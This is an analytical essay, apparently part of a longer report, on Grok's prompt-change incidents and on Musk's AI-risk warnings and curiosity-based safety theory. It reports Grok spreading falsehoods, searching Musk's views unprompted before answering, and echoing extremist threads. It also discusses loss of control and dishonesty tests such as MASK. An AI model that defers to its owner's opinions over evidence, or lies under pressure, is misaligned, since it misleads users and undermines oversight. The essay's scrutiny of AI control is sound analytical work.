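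### Who could change Grok's instructions

Outsiders have been much better at establishing what changed in Grok than who changed it. xAI's February and May explanations both blame an employee. They are the explanations that most need a name or an internal record to support them, and xAI has published neither. Grok's May replies, which Landymore called the closest thing to a "smoking gun" for Musk's personal involvement, are no better evidence than its later denial, since both came from the chatbot.

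If xAI's account is true in both cases, then in February one person could change what a public chatbot said about the company's owner without a colleague's approval, and three months later someone got an even stranger instruction past whatever review existed. Babuschkin said of the February change that "the system is working as it should", because users had spotted the line. That relies on users to catch a bad change after it is live. If the account is false, and someone senior approved either change, the company misled the public about it. The available evidence doesn't show whether xAI's account is true.

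The July incident is harder to excuse because xAI had by then promised to review every change. Either nobody reviewed the instructions xAI later blamed, or a reviewer approved telling Grok to match the tone of whatever thread it was in, even though the network had many neo-Nazis.

To its credit, xAI disclosed more than most of its competitors, and critics could catch the missing lines only because they had a public record to check. Someone at xAI had to remember to update that record by hand. Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

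## Musk's statements on AI risk and truth-seeking, set against Grok's record

The 8 July 2025 announcement that Grok's "inappropriate posts" were being removed included the line "xAI is training only truth-seeking," The Intercept reported. Musk has talked about truth-seeking AI since 2023, and he has presented it as a way to keep AI from wiping out humanity.

### What Musk has said since 2014

Musk was warning about AI before he had an AI company. In October 2014 he told an audience at MIT that "we are summoning the demon" with artificial intelligence, and Fortune reported the remark within days in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014).

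In March 2023, the month he set up xAI, Musk signed an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. Taylor (2023) recalls the letter in *Elon Musk’s AI startup is about to release its tech*, an article about xAI's first product. In April Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". According to TechCentral, he accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie" and said that his alternative "might be the best path to safety". The headline of Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), an Associated Press story, adds that he had called for a halt only weeks before.

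He later began to give numbers. In Riyadh in October 2024, while he was raising billions for xAI, he said that AI was "most likely going to be great" but that there was a 10% to 20% chance "that it goes bad" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). *AI Industry Leaders*, a list of dated quotations compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, quotes him in February 2025 as giving "only 20% chance of annihilation". The next month, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity, and Musk answered 20%, maybe 10%, within five to ten years. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* took that estimate entirely seriously.

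Musk gave no calculation for these figures, and "goes bad" could include outcomes much less severe than extinction. But the figures are consistent with one another, and other prominent people in AI give similar ones. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists his 20% alongside the 10% to 20% given by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to today's AI.

Musk's tone about AI risk has changed more than his estimate of it. At the launch of Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, he wondered whether AI would be good or bad for humanity and thought it would most likely be good. He said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) took its headline from these remarks. Tangermann reported that in the same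 livestream Musk compared AI to a "super genius child" that will eventually outsmart you but that you can encourage to be "truthful, honorable".

By 2026 Musk was saying that humans would lose control of AI. At Davos in January he predicted AI "smarter than any human" by the end of that year or the next, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026). ControlAI quotes him as saying in February that it was "foolish to assume" people could keep control of an AI vastly more intelligent than they are. In October he repeated an old warning that humanity might be only the "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he now suggested that playing that role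 could count as success if superintelligence spread beyond Earth, though he was still concerned about safety.

In Riyadh, Musk expressed both utopian hopes for AI and a fear of extinction in two sentences. Journalists can therefore describe his views in opposite ways and be right. Fortune (2026) wrote in August that he had "consistently painted a utopian picture" of AI, including a prediction that money won't matter by 2036. A month later, Axios listed him among those who fear extinction.

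Al-Sibai doesn't seem to have reported any of these warnings or estimates. In her Grok articles, she covers Musk's other theme, truthfulness, and uses it to mock him. In June 2025, when Grok cited sources Musk disliked, she wrote that it was back to its truth-seeking roots. She portrays Musk as repeatedly getting in the way of the chatbot's truthfulness.

### Why a curious AI might spare people

Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, reported Musk's safety theory in the week xAI went public with its plans. Put as steps, it goes like this:

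1. A company can build an AI whose overriding aim is to understand the universe.
2. People are an unusually interesting part of the universe, so this AI would want to study them.
3. An AI that wants to study people will keep them in existence.

Fortune's *xAI’s ‘rebellious’ Grok chatbot may amuse Elon Musk and his fans* (2023) describes the intended result as a "maximally curious" model, "interested in humanity and therefore predisposed to help it survive".

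This idea has some merit, since engineers would not have to write down a full list of human values, which people have never agreed on. An AI with false beliefs can also do great harm while trying to help. Musk's worry that developers may teach a model to lie is sensible, whatever his motives.

The main problem is the third step, because wanting to know the truth about people does not entail caring about them. A biologist who finds fruit flies fascinating breeds them, alters their genes and kills them when the experiment ends, which benefits the species at the expense of individual flies. A curious AI might likewise keep a small human population under conditions that nobody would choose, or lose interest once it could simulate people accurately. This is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with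 almost any final goal.

A defender of Musk could answer that an AI with enough understanding would also discover that people matter. That assumes there are moral truths that motivate anyone who learns them, which many philosophers reject. Musk's own remark about the super genius child also poses a problem for the theory, because if developers have to encourage an AI to be honorable, curiosity alone isn't enough.

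A more ordinary problem with the first step is that somebody has to decide, during training, which answers count as true. In May 2023, before xAI had a product, the investor Mark Cuban wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2023) that Musk could give more weight to his own tweets and favourite sources, and that the result could be "a virtual Elon". Developers also want chatbots to have qualities other than truthfulness. xAI advertised the first Grok as rebellious, which Fortune's writer called a weird way to try to achieve AI safety.

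### The argument from contrast

In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, set Musk's 2014 "demon" warning against his remark at the Grok 4 launch. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Marcus wrote that Musk had "basically admitted that he doesn't know how to control his own AI", and saw "a kind of reckless indifference" in him. Neowin's *The hypocrisy of Elon Musk and his vision of an AI doomsday* similarly complains that Musk seems to have been warning people about himself.

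Marcus reads more into the July remark than it contains. Musk said that the outcome might be bad and that he would like to see it, but he said nothing about being unable to control Grok. His February 2026 statement comes much closer to admitting a lack of control, although it concerned a future superintelligence.

The fuller argument, which various critics make in pieces, has this form:

- Musk says that AI could destroy humanity, and he offers truth-seeking as the remedy.
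- Grok has spread falsehoods and deferred to its owner.
- Therefore xAI does not reliably control its models, or Musk's warnings do not guide its conduct.

Al-Sibai's articles supply evidence for the second line, but she doesn't draw the conclusion.

Grok's deference to Musk is better evidence that it falls short of his ideal than its falsehoods are, since every chatbot makes mistakes. An instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk, or a search for his opinion before answering, puts his interests or views in place of evidence. It's fair to conclude that Grok was not the AI Musk had described. For the same reason, its record can't refute his safety theory, which is about an AI that nobody has built.

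Musk's defenders can reply that Grok often contradicts him. Morris (2025) reported in *Is Elon Musk a good person?* that Grok told users in January 2025 that Musk was not a good person. Its reasons included labour practices at his companies and his spreading of misinformation.

In a more recent case, on 8 November 2026, Musk asked Grok whether the claims in a meme about slavery were true, and Grok rated them "mostly accurate". Landymore (2026), in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, describes the meme as playing down the Atlantic slave trade and repeating racist myths. Another user then asked whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok said yes, quoted the account's praise of Nazis, and added that Musk had replied to it and reposted it several times before. The headline covers only this second answer, so it is more flattering to Grok than the full exchange.

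A "virtual Elon" would not have written the second answer. It is harder to tell whether Grok was seeking the truth that evening, because it approved the meme when Musk asked and exposed the account when a critic asked. The questions were different, so this could be chance, but a chatbot that agrees with whoever is asking would also give these two replies.

### Does xAI control Grok?

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". By Tuesday, NPR noted, Grok was calling itself MechaHitler. Futurism reported that after the South Africa posts in May, xAI had promised a "24/7 monitoring team" to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. The faulty July update still stayed live for 16 hours.

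That is poor control, but more of xAI's procedures than of a machine with plans of its own. According to xAI, Grok was following the company's own instructions in July. A person who had worked with Grok models told The Information, in a report Tangermann cites, that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies and that the new version seemed to lack basic controls that developers usually add after the first stage of training. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions are closer to what AI safety researchers worry about, because by all accounts nobody had asked it to run them.

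Some of the incidents critics cite may be good reasons to distrust xAI without showing that it can't steer its models. Futurism suggests that Musk was involved in the May change to the prompt. If he was, Grok was doing roughly what its owner wanted, and the episode shows that one man has too much control over a public chatbot. The same goes for the prompt edits that moved Grok's political answers to the right.

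Musk has also been inconsistent about how AI will affect people. He once posted that AI would "one-shot the human limbic system", meaning it would overwhelm the part of the brain that handles emotion. He then predicted that it would raise the birth rate, because "we're gonna program it that way", Futurism reported.

xAI's best defence is that offensive posts and human extinction are different problems. A rude chatbot has no special ability to kill anyone, and a perfectly polite one might help a terrorist or deceive its developers. xAI also corrected most of the faults within hours or days, and it published its prompts, if incompletely. All of this is true, and it should stop anyone from treating MechaHitler as a small-scale rehearsal for the end of the world.

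xAI's method was to release a change, wait for complaints and then repair the damage. This works reasonably well for posts on X, but it would not work for the disasters Musk describes, in which a developer might get no second attempt. xAI may well take more care over biological weapons than over jokes, but letting an unreviewed instruction through twice in one year gives outsiders some reason to doubt its care in other areas.

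### Do the warnings guide the company?

Fearing AI while building it isn't hypocritical in itself. If somebody is going to build it anyway, a worried person might reasonably want to build it too, provided he would do it more safely than the others.

Musk reportedly gave a version of this reasoning in August 2026 to the staff of Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. He said that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, so SpaceX had to build it before others did. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) objects that if nobody can control AI, it makes no difference who builds it first. But the first builder might shape an AI's values before losing control of it, as a parent might with a super genius child. Landymore also notes, however, that Musk did not coherently argue that his company would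 be the safer one. Without that argument, his reasoning supports only a race to build AI first.

Musk's other remarks at the meeting suggest that the race mattered to him for its own sake. According to Pearl (2026), in *Not 'Used to Losing'*, he said that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing. Everything known about the meeting comes from The Information and its five anonymous sources, so his exact wording is uncertain. Musk had expressed a similar sentiment in May 2023, when he called himself "a huge idiot" for having left OpenAI before it took off (Fortune, 2023).

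There is some evidence, however, that Musk considers safety work worth inspecting, at least at a competitor. In a 2026 post quoted by Willison, he said that he had spent a lot of time with senior staff at Anthropic to understand how they "ensure Claude is good for humanity", and that he was impressed. He used to call the company "Misanthropic".

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, Fortune (2025) reported. Leading developers usually publish such a report, often called a system card or model card, with a major new model. It describes how they tested the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. xAI may have run such tests privately, but Musk puts the chance of annihilation at up to 20%, so he has more reason than most to publish the results. The omission is stronger evidence that his warnings do not guide the company than anything Grok posted, because it cannot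 be blamed on X users.

xAI has since done more. In August 2025, about six weeks after the launch, it published a model card for Grok 4 and a *Risk Management Framework*, and it has issued model cards for later versions, including Grok 4.1. The framework covers misuse for biological and chemical weapons as well as loss of control. It also sets a limit on dishonesty, using a test called MASK that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise holds to be true. To be released, a model had to lie in fewer than half of the cases, which is not a demanding standard for an AI that is supposed to save humanity by seeking the truth.
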